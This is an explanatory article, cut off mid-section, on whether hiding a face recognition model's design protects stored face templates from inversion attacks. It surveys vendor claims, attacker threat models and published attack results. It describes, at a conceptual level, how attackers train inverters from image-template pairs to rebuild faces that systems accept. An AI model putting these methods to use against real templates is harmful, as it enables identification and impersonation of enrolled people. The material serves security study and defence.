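# Does concealing a face recognition model's architecture protect its templates against inversion?

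## Face templates and the claim that they cannot be reversed

A face recognition system decides whether two images show the same person. In most systems, a neural network called the extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, and the system compares the lists. The list that the system stores for an enrolled person is a face template. Research papers also call it an "embedding" or a "feature vector".

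Companies that sell face recognition have often told their customers that nobody can turn a template back into a face. According to Gomez-Barrero and Galbally (2024), researchers commonly believed this too in the field's early years, but later attacks disproved it by using unprotected templates to build synthetic samples that match the genuine ones. This is called template inversion, and it is usually done with an inverter, a second neural network that learns to turn templates into face images.

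Those attacks leave open whether concealing the extractor protects its templates. Vendors seldom publish an extractor's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or its weights (the numbers set during training). Without these, an attacker would not know what function to invert, so the templates might be safe even if they are invertible in principle. That depends on what an attacker needs to invert them.

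### From a face to a yes or no

Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* describes four steps for the face login in Windows 10. The software finds the face in the camera stream and locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth. It checks that the head points to within 15 degrees of the camera. It then takes thousands of samples from different areas of the face, using the landmarks as anchors, and builds a representation, which at its most basic is a histogram of light and dark differences around particular points. Finally, it compares that representation with the enrolled ones.

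Newer systems generally use a deep neural network for the third step. IDEMIA (2025), a French maker of identity systems, writes that its face recognition "relies considerably on deep learning techniques", like that of most other high performers. The input is not always an ordinary photograph. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, Face ID projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to make a depth map, and also captures a flat infrared image. Neural-network hardware inside the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the device's chip, turns these into what Apple calls a mathematical representation.

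Templates are small. *On the Adversarial Inversion of Deep Biometric Representations* (Tangari, Keskar and colleagues, 2021) attacks five public face extractors, which produce templates of 128, 512 or 2,048 numbers.

To compare two templates a and b, many systems compute their cosine similarity:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result, s, is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system accepts the match if s reaches a fixed threshold. *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates by Learning Latent Space* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel) shows six faces reconstructed from the templates of ArcFace, a widely used extractor, with similarities to the originals between 0.602 and 0.815. A system would accept the lowest-scoring face only if its operator had set the threshold at 0.602 or lower.

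The false match rate, which many papers and vendors call the false accept rate, is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. A higher match threshold lowers this rate but rejects more genuine users. Microsoft gives a false match rate below 1 in 100,000 for Windows Hello, with fewer than 5% of genuine attempts failing. Suprema, a South Korean maker of access-control terminals, certifies a rate of at most 1 in 5,000,000 for two of its face terminals, with up to 1% of genuine attempts failing.

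The main measure in the attack literature is the attack success rate, the share of reconstructed faces that the target system accepts as the enrolled person at a stated false match rate. Tangari and colleagues report theirs at a false match rate of 1%. Microsoft's limit is a thousand times stricter, and a reconstruction that passes at 1% may well fail there, so an attack success rate means very little without its false match rate.

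### What a stolen template is worth

A face recognition system stores a template of each enrolled face to compare new faces against. A password system instead stores a hash, a scrambled value that changes completely if one character of the password changes. This works because the user types the same password every time. Two photographs of one face never give exactly the same template, so a system that compared ordinary hashes would reject even the people enrolled in it. Tangari and colleagues note that current systems therefore match unencrypted templates, even where they encrypt them in storage.

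Researchers have designed protected templates, which a system transforms, encrypts or hashes before storage but can still match. Biometric Update reported in January 2026 that practical adoption lags behind two decades of academic work (*Researchers warn biometric template protection still not adopted by industry*).

Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Face* explains that templates made for a one-off comparison in the company's cloud face recognition service expire within 24 hours, while those of people enrolled in a group remain until the customer deletes them. Because they can last longer, the enrolled templates are more useful to an attacker.

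*LBFTI* (2026), a paper on a recent inversion method, lists database leaks, insider breaches and interception in transit as ways to obtain a template. Tangari and colleagues add phone malware, and cite the exposure of 23 gigabytes of data from the access-control platform Biostar 2. Encryption on the device helps against only some intruders. *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), an account on the security blog Insinuator of research for the German Federal Office for Information Security, shows that a local administrator can decrypt the database header, which holds the template key, and then use that key to decrypt the templates.

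An attacker who inverts a template gets a picture of the person's face, which can reveal who they are even if the stolen record carried no name. The attacker may also gain entry to the system that leaked the template, or to another system in which the person has enrolled. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) defines the attack using two systems, the victim that leaks the template and the target that the attacker tries to enter, which may be the same. A person whose template is stolen cannot change their face the way they could change a stolen password.

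Unlocking a physical device takes more than a good reconstruction. Windows Hello's infrared camera does not register an ordinary photograph as a face, and Face ID checks depth. Experiments that feed reconstructed images directly into the extractor bypass these obstacles. The obstacles come from the sensor and do not depend on whether the template can be inverted.

Researchers score attacks in two ways, which correspond to the two kinds of entry. In the same-image test, they compare the reconstruction with the image that produced the stolen template, while in the same-person test they compare it with another image of that person. The same-person test is harder because two genuine photographs of one face already differ in light, pose and expression, and the reconstruction's errors add to those differences.

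Both tests come from *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017), where they are called type-I and type-II attacks. The team reconstructed faces from templates made by the extractor FaceNet and searched for each one in a gallery of 994 photographs. Their best inverter ranked the right person first in 96.58% of same-image searches and 92.84% of same-person searches. The gap is small partly because the second figure comes from photographs taken in the same session as the gallery's, and photographs taken months apart are harder to match.

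The same-image test resembles an attack on the system that leaked the template, because the reconstruction has to match that stored template. If the attacker wants to enter another system, the same-person test is more relevant, since the victim will have enrolled there with a different picture.

### What vendors have said

IDEMIA makes the most absolute claim. In undated slides about its access-control products, hosted on Macalester College's website, the company says that turning one of its templates back into "the original image" is "technically impossible". The slides cover VisionPass, a face recognition terminal, so the claim is not limited to fingerprints.

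Tangari and colleagues open their paper with three more statements, two from Apple and one from Microsoft. Apple says of Touch ID, its fingerprint reader, that it "isn't possible for someone to reverse engineer your actual fingerprint image" from the stored data. Apple makes a weaker claim about Face ID, saying only that the device discards face images once it has calculated the mathematical representation. Microsoft says that for every biometric in Windows Hello, stolen data "cannot be converted back into a raw biometric sample" that the sensor would recognise.

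Apple's *Touch ID & Privacy* (2025), dated 12 December, contains the fingerprint sentence unchanged, and so did Apple's *About Touch ID advanced security technology* in July 2026. The companion page on faces, Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025), has no equivalent statement about face templates. It says that the data is encrypted with a key available only to the Secure Enclave and never leaves the device. Citing Apple as claiming that face templates are irreversible therefore stretches a statement about fingerprints.

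It is less clear whether Microsoft still makes the claim. In a thread that melbar4 (2021) opened on the company's question-and-answer forum, another user pasted the passage from Microsoft's documentation. The passage presented the claim as a second defence, after the point that local storage leaves an attacker "no single collection point" to compromise. Microsoft's current overview, *Windows Hello for Business*, keeps the point about local storage almost word for word but omits the claim about conversion. This is only one page, so Microsoft may still hold the view.

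Smaller vendors still claim that face templates cannot be reversed. TimeTec, which sells attendance and access systems, describes its face template as "non-reversible to the original image". Suprema certifies that reproducing the original image well enough for an expert to prove the person's identity "is not possible".

These statements rest on very different kinds of reasons, only some of which have to do with concealment.

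TimeTec adds that it stores templates in a proprietary format which only its own products can read. Suprema refers to its patented infrared technology and algorithm. A vendor text on finger templates, *Discussion of the Template Type Its Inability to Be Reverse Engineered*, likewise concludes from a patented formula that nobody can reverse the result. These claims rely on outsiders not having the algorithm, but patents are published and so do not keep it secret. In a modern system, the trained weights are typically what stays secret.

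Suprema also says that 256-bit AES encryption makes it "very difficult to access the necessary data". Biometric Update, a trade publication, similarly calls templates "practically impossible" to reverse if properly encrypted. That may be true, but this protection comes from the encryption key and would apply equally to an encrypted photograph. It ends when an attacker gets the key or reads the template during matching.

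Only Apple argues that lost information prevents a template from being reversed. Touch ID maps the angles of the ridges in the skin. Apple calls this "a lossy process" that discards the fine detail needed to reconstruct the fingerprint. If that is right, publishing the algorithm would not help anyone do so, because the detail is gone. Apple does not extend the argument to Face ID.

A list of 128 numbers cannot hold every pixel of a photograph, so no inverter can guarantee the exact original. But an attacker only needs an image that the system accepts. If E is the extractor, t the stolen template and x a reconstructed image, the attack works on the leaking system when the similarity score s(E(x), t) reaches the threshold, even if x has the wrong background or haircut. A template that had lost the information needed for this would also be useless for recognition. IDEMIA's sentence, read literally,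 rules out only the recovery of "the original image", so it could be true of a system that accepted reconstructed faces every time. Microsoft makes the stronger claim that the sensor would not recognise the reconstructed image.

### Three things an attacker may lack

When an attacker holds a stolen template and the vendor has concealed the extractor, "concealed" can describe quite different situations. The attacker may lack the extractor's architecture and weights, query access (the ability to submit images to the extractor and read the templates it returns), or image-template pairs (face images with the templates this extractor gives for them).

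Papers usually sort attacks into white-box and black-box, according to whether the attacker knows the extractor's architecture and weights. In most of this literature, a black-box attacker lacks only that knowledge and can still run the extractor. *LBFTI* lets its black-box attacker submit arbitrary face images, collect the templates, and so assemble a large training set of image-template pairs. *GMoE-FTI* (2026), which covers an inverter meant to work across several kinds of extractor, makes the same assumption and calls it prevalent in earlier work and "aligned with real-world scenarios". The 2024 paper on foundation models says this access would likely come through an online interface or a software development kit, which a vendor supplies so that customers can build the extractor into their own products.

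How realistic it is for an attacker to collect pairs of images and templates depends on the product. Microsoft's cloud service returns a random identifier for each submitted image, a new one each time even for the same face. It does not return the template, so customers cannot collect pairs by submitting images.

An attacker without query access can also obtain pairs, for instance if a breach exposes enrolment photographs along with their templates. *Reconstruction of Privacy-Sensitive Data from Protected Templates* (2019) distinguishes an attacker who already has the pairs from one who computes them by using the model as a black box. Both then train a network on the pairs. The possible attackers are as follows.

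| Attacker | Architecture and weights | Query access | Image-template pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes, by running a copy | As many as wanted |
| Black-box, in the usual sense | No | Yes | As many as the queries yield |
| Pairs only | No | No | A fixed number |
| Template only | No | No | None |

The bottom row covers the situation that vendors' assurances suggest, in which a thief has only a stolen list of numbers. Few papers study it. Tangari and colleagues do, though their attacker assumes at first that the hidden extractor derives from some publicly available network. *Model-Free Template Reconstruction Attack with Feature Converter* also distinguishes its attack from both white-box and black-box attacks. Most published success rates are for the second row, where the vendor keeps the design secret but the attacker can collect as many outputs as the system will return.

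## The theoretical argument: why an inverter needs examples and not the architecture

An attacker can reverse an extractor without knowing how it works inside, given enough examples of its inputs and outputs. An extractor simple enough to invert by hand shows why.

### A toy extractor

Suppose a face consists of two numbers, (a, b), and a hidden extractor turns it into the template (2a + b, a + 3b). The attacker does not know this formula but can query the extractor. Submitting the face (1, 0) returns (2, 1), and submitting (0, 1) returns (1, 3).

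The attacker now assumes that the extractor is linear, so that adding two faces adds their templates and doubling a face doubles its template. Any face (a, b) is a times (1, 0) plus b times (0, 1). Its template (p, q) must therefore be a times (2, 1) plus b times (1, 3):

2a + b = p

a + 3b = q

Solving for the face gives a = (3p − q)/5 and b = (2q − p)/5. For a stolen template of (5, 5), these formulas correctly return the face (2, 1).

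The attacker never learned how the extractor computes its answers. The same two queries would give the same inverse whether the extractor multiplies and adds, looks the answers up in a table, or passes the numbers through a hundred layers.

The attacker did not have to choose the queries either. A breach that exposed the faces (1, 1) and (1, 2) with their templates, (3, 4) and (4, 7), would also be enough. The faces (1, 1) and (2, 2) would not, because a linear extractor always gives the second face twice the template of the first. Without any pairs, the attacker can rule out only the face (0, 0), since for any other face some linear extractor produces the stolen template (5, 5). Concealment therefore protects this toy template until the attacker obtains pairs.

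Real extractors are not linear, though a linear approximation can work surprisingly well. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai et al.) cites an older method built on a linear model. At a false match rate of 1%, a commercial matcher that predated deep extractors accepted the method's reconstructions in 73% of attempts when comparing them with the original images.

### The training objective

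For a modern extractor, the attacker replaces the two equations with a neural network and fits it to examples. Write f for the hidden extractor and g for the inverter. Training chooses g to

minimise the average of R(x, g(f(x))) over face images x

where R measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original image. This is the objective that Mai and colleagues use. In each round of training, the attacker takes a photograph x, obtains its template y = f(x), runs the inverter to get a reconstruction x′ = g(y), and computes R. The attacker then adjusts the inverter's weights, θ, in the direction that reduces R. By the chain rule, that direction depends on

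dR/dθ = (∂R/∂x′) · (∂x′/∂θ)

The attacker chose the measure R, which gives the first factor, and built the inverter, which gives the second. The extractor contributes only y, a fixed list of numbers. An attacker who had a file of photographs and their templates, but not the extractor, could therefore train the inverter in exactly the same way.

The file would have to be large. Mai and colleagues trained on about 19.2 million images. They wanted images of many different people, because one person's templates are so alike that together they are little more useful than a single example. The public collection VGG-Face has plenty of photographs but only 2,622 people, so the team trained a second network to generate artificial faces and ran those through the extractor. This requires query access, because a leaked file of pairs gives an attacker no way to get templates for new faces.

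Examples are not enough to invert every function. An attacker could record millions of passwords with their hashes and still be unable to reverse the hash of a new password, because similar passwords have unrelated hashes. A face extractor lacks this protection, since it has to give similar templates to two photographs of the same person.

Strictly, that only guarantees regularity within one person's photographs. To handle faces outside its training set, an inverter also needs some regularity between people. The objective does not specify how many pairs that takes, so the number has to be found by experiment.

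### Filling in what the extractor discards

The toy extractor kept enough information to recover both numbers. Suppose instead that it stored only 2a + b. A template of 5 would then fit (2, 1), (1, 3), (0, 5) and every other face on the same line, and no number of queries would tell them apart. An attacker who knows what faces usually look like could still choose between them. If b is nearly always half of a in the attacker's collection, (2, 1) is the only plausible answer. Statisticians call this knowledge a prior, and an attacker can get one from any large set of face photographs, even if none come from the target system.

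In the training objective, the prior enters through the average over face images. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), which trained networks to recover images from their feature vectors, derives the ideal inverter when R is the squared difference between pixels:

g(y) = E[x | f(x) = y]

This is the average of all images that share the template y, weighted by how common each one is. Where the template doesn't determine a detail, such as the background, the inverter fills in the average of that detail across those images.

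The average of the faces that share a template is blurry, as *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) found when inverting an image-recognition network, and its own template may not match theirs. If each face were a single number and the extractor squared it to make the template, the faces 2 and −2 would both have the template 4, but their average, 0, would have the template 0. An inverter that minimised squared error would return that average, and the system would reject it, even though it would accept either of the two faces.

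The 2016 paper addressed this problem by comparing images by their features as well as their pixels. A separate network extracts the features, and comparing them preserves the details that matter to perception. The paper also added adversarial training, in which another network learns to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs and the inverter learns to fool it. The method still worked well without the pixel comparison, though training was less stable and the images had flaws at their borders.

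Another reason Mai and colleagues avoid comparing pixels is that a good extractor discards much of what varies between photographs of the same person, such as lighting and expression. Pixel error penalises the inverter for failing to restore these details, which an attacker doesn't need. Instead, they feed the original and the reconstruction into VGG-19, a public image-recognition network, and take R to be half the squared difference between the outputs of one of its middle layers.

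### What concealment takes away

Since the reconstruction's template has to be close to the stolen one, the direct approach is to add an identity term to the objective, D(f(g(y)), y), where D is a distance between templates. The extractor now has to process the inverter's output. If y′ = f(x′) is the template of the reconstruction, the chain rule gives

dD/dθ = (∂D/∂y′) · (∂y′/∂x′) · (∂x′/∂θ)

The middle factor is the extractor's gradient, which describes how each number in the template changes with each pixel. Calculating it directly requires the architecture and weights, so an attacker can't do this when the architecture is concealed. An attacker with query access can still submit the reconstruction and measure how far its template is from the stolen one, but can't tell from that single distance which pixels to change.

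*Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (2024) divides inversion methods into white-box and black-box. White-box methods use the extractor while training the inverter or in gradient-based optimisation, whereas black-box methods can use it only in optimisation that needs no gradient. Lacking the gradient is a handicap because several inversion methods depend on it, and *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023) notes that the gradient "is not always available in practice". Attackers can compensate for the missing gradient in two ways.

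One option is to use another network to measure the likeness. *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019) suggests an open-source face model, h. During training, the attacker has the original photograph x and can compare h(x′) with h(x). The gradient then runs through h, which is public. The attacker cannot compare h(x′) with the stolen template, because the numbers that two independently trained models produce do not correspond. The paper concedes that h may have "utterly different characteristics" from the hidden extractor, and recommends combining several models because each tends to focus on different features. Mai and colleagues use VGG-19 for the same purpose, although it is not a face recognition network.

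The attacker can judge reconstructions more accurately by training a copy of the hidden extractor to reproduce its outputs. According to *Controllable Inversion*, *Vec2Face* (2020) distills knowledge from a black-box model in this way, which requires a large training set with several images of each person. If the copy is good, its templates can be compared directly with the stolen one.

In both cases the attacker is optimising for a substitute model, and an image that works on the substitute may not work on the real extractor. How much this weakens the attack depends on how similar the two models are in which faces they represent as alike.

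The other way is to search without the gradient, using the hidden extractor's output to score each guess. With the toy template (5, 5) as the target and (1, 1) as the first guess, the first query returns (3, 4), a squared distance of 5 from the target. Raising b to 2 returns (4, 7), which is no closer. Raising a to 2 instead returns (5, 5), an exact match after three queries.

This takes many queries for real images. A colour image of 160 by 160 pixels contains 76,800 numbers, so nudging each of them once would take 76,800 queries for a single step. Searching over a shorter description of the face reduces that number. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) uses eigenfaces, which are standard patterns that produce different faces when mixed in different proportions. With 100 patterns, a step would take about 100 queries. The search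 needs access to the extractor during the attack, so an attacker who has only a leaked set of pairs cannot use it. That attacker can still train an inverter, using a public network to evaluate its output.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long assumed that the opponent knows the method. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the second of Kerckhoffs's six requirements for military ciphers is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without trouble. By the system he meant its material part, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. The key stays secret, and the correspondents must be able to change it at will. He reasoned that if too many people hold a secret system, every engagement in which one of them takes part may compromise it.

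Much the same applies to an extractor that a vendor installs in thousands of door terminals or ships to customers as a software kit. The weights make a poor key, even though they are millions of secret numbers. A vendor that changes them has to recompute every enrolled template, either from stored photographs or by enrolling everyone again. Customers who run the same version also share the same weights. And a good cipher keeps its key safe even from someone who collects many messages with their encryptions, whereas an inverter learns from the equivalent pairs of face images and templates.

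There is still a good case for secrecy as an added layer. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume the design is known, but they don't have to publish it. If a vendor's templates would be safe with the design public, hiding the weights loses no protection and denies attackers the gradient. Kerckhoffs limited his requirements to systems that serve many commanders for an indefinite time, and thought many ingenious schemes would do for a brief exchange between a few isolated people. If an extractor runs only on the vendor's servers and never releases a template, at least few people have access to it. An attacker who steals templates from it, but has no image-template pairs and cannot query it, is like someone who has (5, 5) but no idea what formula produced it.

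The blog Financial Cryptography (2004) doubts that the second requirement matters more than the others, observing that plenty of systems "deliver security through obscurity". The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* takes the orthodox view that the principle remains a main design principle of modern cryptosystems.

The main weakness of relying on secrecy to protect face templates is that the secret has to last for years. Kerckhoffs reports that some authorities would accept a breakable cipher because wartime orders matter for only three or four hours. He replied that many messages stay sensitive for longer, and that once the enemy has broken one, they can immediately read every later message in the same key. Both replies apply to face templates. A thief can keep a stolen database until the weights leak or a copy of the software turns up, and the faces will still belong to the same people.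 A single trained inverter then works on every template from that extractor.

### The threat models of ISO/IEC 30136

ISO/IEC 30136, *Performance testing of biometric template protection schemes* (ISO, 2018), is the international standard for testing protected templates. Its threat models set out what a tester should assume an attacker has, which is useful here even though the standard does not cover a vendor who stores plain templates and relies on concealment alone.

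Rane (2014) presented the working draft in *Performance Testing of Biometric Template Protection Schemes* and already listed Kerckhoffs's principle by name as an attack model, in which the adversary knows the algorithm and its parameters but not the keys. Rane also said that anyone who reports a security figure must state the attack model it is based on.

The 2018 edition has a naive model, a collision model and a group of general models. The table combines the summaries in Nandakumar's *Biometric Matching in Encrypted Domain* and Gomez-Barrero's *ISO/IEC 30136 Performance Testing of Template Protection Schemes* (2025), and adds what each model implies for a concealed design.

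| Model | What the attacker has | Is the design still secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Stolen records and the system as a black box, but no knowledge of its workings and no large biometric database | Yes |
| Collision | A large biometric database, and a protection system that produces similar records | Not necessarily known, but the attacker can try real faces until one matches |
| General, standard variant | Full knowledge of the protection scheme, but not its keys | No |
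| General, advanced variant | The same, plus the ability to run the parts that use the keys | No |
| General, full disclosure | The same, plus the keys | No |

Assumptions about what the attacker knows and has can greatly change a security estimate. In *A Generalized Framework for Privacy and Security Assessment of Biometric Template Protection*, Zhou (2012) assessed a scheme for 3D faces that ties a random 71-bit secret to the template, so that only a similar face can recover it. A naive attacker has to guess the secret, which takes 2^70 attempts on average. An attacker who knows the algorithm and how face features are distributed needs about 2,200 attempts (roughly 2^11). One who has a large amount of biometric data needs about 89, because the system wrongly accepts 1.12% of strangers. Security fell in the same order for iris and fingerprint schemes.

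Revealing the algorithm accounts for only part of the drop from 2^70 to 2^11, because the attacker also gains the statistics of faces. The collision figure is a bigger problem for concealment, because hiding the design doesn't lower the false match rate. Similarly, an attacker could get into a plain-template system that accepts one stranger in 100,000 after roughly 100,000 attempts with real faces, if the system allowed that many.

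ISO is revising the standard and still lists the 2018 edition as published, but marks it for replacement. According to ISO, the draft of the second edition was in a twelve-week vote in June 2026, under a new title that begins with "Evaluation and testing" instead of "Performance testing". The German standards body, DIN, took comments until 20 August 2026 on a draft dated May (DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 30136* (2026)). DIN lists an earlier draft, dated February and under the old title, as withdrawn. Gomez-Barrero says that the revision includes a measure of how easily someone can link two protected templates of one person. ISO gives the draft the same scope as the 2018 edition.

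A vendor who relies on concealment is in effect assuming the naive model. The usual black-box attacker in the inversion literature is stronger than the naive model's attacker, since anyone can download a large set of face photographs, but weaker than the attacker in the general models, who knows the scheme fully. Attackers often don't need that knowledge. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021) defeats methods meant to keep a template from revealing traits such as sex, using only a small database and the ability to run each method as a black box.

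The vendor might argue that the extractor's weights should count as one of the secrets that the standard variant leaves intact, but recent practice is to treat model weights as public. For example, *From Classification to Consistent Templates* (2026) proposes a protection scheme built on neural classifiers and assesses it under full disclosure, treating the classifiers' architectures and trained parameters as public. Even if the weights did count as a key, the advanced variant allows the attacker to run whatever uses the key. For an extractor, that means query access, which is enough to collect the pairs that train an inverter.

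## Experiments in which the attacker can query the hidden model freely

An attacker with query access can collect images and their templates to train an inverter, but its success on real faces has to be measured experimentally. Researchers do this by treating a public extractor as hidden, using it only to turn images into templates and ignoring its weights. Some then repeat the attack with the weights. The difference between the two success rates is the most direct measure of how much concealment protects templates.

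### NbNet

*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, which first appeared in 2017, introduced an inverter called NbNet, short for "neighborly de-convolutional neural network". It passes a template of 128 numbers through six blocks to build an image. The first block produces a 5 by 5 grid, and each later block doubles the width and height, ending at 160 by 160 pixels.

At every stage, the network holds many partial versions of the image, called channels, which later stages combine. In an ordinary network of this type, many channels are noisy or repeat one another. An NbNet block computes half of its channels from the previous block and the rest from other channels in the same block, which adds detail. Each new group of channels uses only the group before it in the NbNet-A variant, and all the earlier groups in the block in NbNet-B.

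The team trained NbNet in four steps:

1. They trained a face generator on public photographs, so that it could turn random numbers into new faces.
2. They generated faces in batches of 64 and ran each face through the hidden extractor to get its template.
3. Over 300,000 batches, they adjusted the inverter to reduce the pixel loss, which is the average difference between the pixels of the original and those of the reconstruction.
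4. Over another 100,000 batches, they reduced the perceptual loss instead, which is the comparison of VGG-19 features described earlier.

The "hidden" extractor was an unmodified open-source version of FaceNet. The team argued that a real attacker could get the same access by buying a vendor's software development kit.

The table gives success rates at a false match rate of 0.1% on LFW, a collection of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people. The last row shows how often FaceNet accepted genuine photographs.

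| Inverter | Training faces | Loss | Same-image test | Same-person test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NbNet-B | Photographs only | Pixel | 72.53% | 27.38% |
| NbNet-B | Generated | Pixel | 89.52% | 37.09% |
| NbNet-B | Generated | Pixel, then perceptual | 94.37% | 58.05% |
| NbNet-A | Generated | Pixel, then perceptual | 95.20% | 53.91% |
| None (genuine photographs) | – | – | 100% | 97.33% |

The two best figures, 95.20% and 58.05%, appear together in the paper's abstract but come from different variants. Both are slightly conservative because the team subtracted one standard deviation from the average of ten trials. In the same-person test, generated faces added about 10 percentage points and the perceptual loss added another 21. Neither improvement requires knowledge of FaceNet's design.

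The attacker's choice of photographs strongly affected the results. Mai and colleagues also tested on FRGC, a collection of frontal photographs, where the inverters whose face generator was trained on web photographs reached at most 32.66% in the same-image test. An inverter based on Multi-PIE, a set of frontal photographs of only 337 people, reached 73.76% in that test and 38.39% in the same-person test. An attacker who can guess what the enrolment photographs look like therefore has an advantage, whether or not the extractor is secret.

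NbNet requires the extractor to process 19.2 million faces in the first 300,000 batches and another 6.4 million in the last 100,000. This is practical for an attacker running a purchased kit on their own computers, but an online service that charges for each query, or counts them, would be a much less convenient target.

### Borrowing a face generator

NbNet had to learn both what faces look like and how the extractor encodes them. More recent attacks avoid having to learn what faces look like by using a public, pretrained face generator. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel use StyleGAN3, which produces realistic faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in two stages. A mapping network turns 512 random numbers into an intermediate code, and a synthesis network turns that code into a face. The attacker leaves the synthesis network unchanged and trains only a new two-layer mapping network, which takes a template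 and eight random numbers and produces the intermediate code for a matching face.

The training loss combines the difference in pixels with a comparison by a face recognition model, and the attacker needs that model's gradient. A white-box attacker uses the extractor under attack, and a black-box attacker uses a public substitute. "Black-box" in these experiments therefore means query access to the hidden extractor plus full knowledge of a different one. The second requirement is easy to meet because accurate face recognition models are free to download.

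The new mapping network must also produce codes that the synthesis network can turn into a face. To ensure this, the attacker trains a critic, a network that learns to distinguish the new codes from StyleGAN3's own. In a white-box attack on ArcFace, the success rate on LFW was 86.82% with the critic and 0.02% without it. The rate was 57.18% when the mapping network produced StyleGAN3's random input instead of the intermediate code.

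The team trained on 90% of a public collection of 70,000 photographs, which took about two days on a single graphics card. In *Template Inversion Attack using Synthetic Face Images against Real Face Recognition Systems*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel later trained their attack on only 25,000 faces, all generated by StyleGAN3, so it needs no photographs of real people. The attacker also knows the exact code behind each generated face, so the mapping network can learn to predict that code directly.

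That is about a thousandth as many faces as NbNet used. A query limit that would have stopped NbNet might not stop this attack. Attacks that translate templates between models need even fewer pairs.

The attack works better on some people than on others. In the failures that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel show, the similarity between original and reconstruction was as low as 0.098. They noticed that elderly and dark-skinned people were among those affected, and they attribute the failures to biases in the photographs used to train the extractor, StyleGAN3 and their own mapping network.

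### White-box and black-box attacks on the same extractors

ArcFace and ElasticFace are public, so the two researchers could attack each extractor with and without using its weights. Both the white-box and black-box attackers query the target extractor for templates. The white-box attacker also uses the target in the training loss, while the black-box attacker has to use the other extractor there (ElasticFace when attacking ArcFace, and vice versa).

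The table combines both papers' results at a false match rate of 0.1%. The first two rows are for the inverter trained on real photographs, and the other four are for the inverter trained on generated faces. MOBIO contains phone pictures of 150 people, AgeDB contains pictures of famous people at widely different ages, and IJB-C contains 31,334 images of 3,531 people. The attacker is trying to enter the system that leaked the template, so these figures are closest to the same-image test.

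| Training faces | Test collection | ArcFace, white-box | ArcFace, black-box | ElasticFace, white-box | ElasticFace, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | MOBIO | 92.38% | 81.90% | 87.62% | 89.05% |
| Real | LFW | 86.82% | 77.16% | 82.52% | 83.43% |
| Generated | MOBIO | 84.76% | 80.00% | 87.62% | 86.67% |
| Generated | LFW | 85.01% | 71.31% | 80.41% | 81.70% |
| Generated | AgeDB | 60.03% | 42.35% | 61.84% | 62.43% |
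| Generated | IJB-C | 45.42% | 25.93% | 33.42% | 32.73% |

Hiding ArcFace's weights lowered the attacker's success rate by about 5 to 19 percentage points, while hiding ElasticFace's weights changed it by no more than 1.5 points. The black-box attacker did slightly better in four of the six ElasticFace comparisons, but differences this small mean little. The MOBIO rates look like fractions of 210 reconstructions, in which case the 1.43-point difference in the first row amounts to three faces.

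The results probably differ because ArcFace is the more accurate extractor. At the same false match rate, it accepts 96.40% of genuine pairs on LFW, compared with 94.70% for ElasticFace. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also attacked a third extractor, HRNet, using each of the two in the loss. They succeeded in 48.22% of attempts on LFW with ArcFace and 43.71% with ElasticFace, and concluded that a more accurate recogniser is more useful for guiding training. An attacker without access to ElasticFace's internals can therefore use ArcFace instead with no disadvantage, whereas one without access to ArcFace's internals has to use a less accurate model.

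If that is right, the value of concealment depends on how much better the hidden extractor is than the best public one. A vendor whose extractor is no better gains almost no protection against this attack, while one whose extractor is much better may gain more than the table indicates.

Concealment may also protect templates more at stricter thresholds. With the inverter trained on real photographs, hiding ArcFace lowered the attacker's success rate on LFW by 5.79 points at a false match rate of 1%, and by 9.66 points at 0.1%. With the other inverter, the reduction also grew on LFW, AgeDB and IJB-C, but it shrank on MOBIO. The tests stop at 0.1%, which is a hundred times the rate Microsoft gives for Windows Hello.

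The later paper includes ablation tests, which remove one part of the attack at a time and help separate the value of the hidden weights from the value of having any face recognition model. With only query access and StyleGAN3, and no recognition model in the loss, the attack on ArcFace succeeded in 27.54% of attempts on LFW. Using ElasticFace, a public model, in the loss raised this to 71.31%, and using ArcFace itself raised it to 85.01%. ElasticFace therefore provided roughly three quarters of the improvement that ArcFace did, and attackers can still use it when a vendor hides its own model.

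Other systems also accepted the reconstructions. Using ArcFace templates from LFW, the white-box attacker entered an ElasticFace system in 74.20% of attempts and an HRNet system in 36.57%, compared with 68.06% and 28.45% for the black-box attacker. HRNet's figures are low partly because it accepts only 78.43% of genuine pairs at this threshold. With ElasticFace templates, the black-box attacker, who used ArcFace in the loss, did better than the white-box attacker against all five target systems on both MOBIO and LFW.

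The attack also worked when Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel displayed reconstructed MOBIO faces on a tablet in front of three phone cameras instead of injecting image files directly into the extractor. An ArcFace system accepted 77.62% to 80.00% of the black-box reconstructions shown this way, compared with 80.76% of those injected as files. The paper describes no check for a live face, though many real products would add one.

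These comparisons may understate how much the weights help an attacker, because both attackers train the same kind of inverter. An attacker with the weights could also adjust each reconstruction by following the extractor's gradient until its template matched the stolen one more closely. Some older white-box methods work this way, but the published comparison doesn't include the older methods because their code is not public.

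### Searching for one face at a time

An attacker with query access can skip the training and search for a face that matches a particular template, as the eigenface method described earlier does. Two other methods search over StyleGAN's random input.

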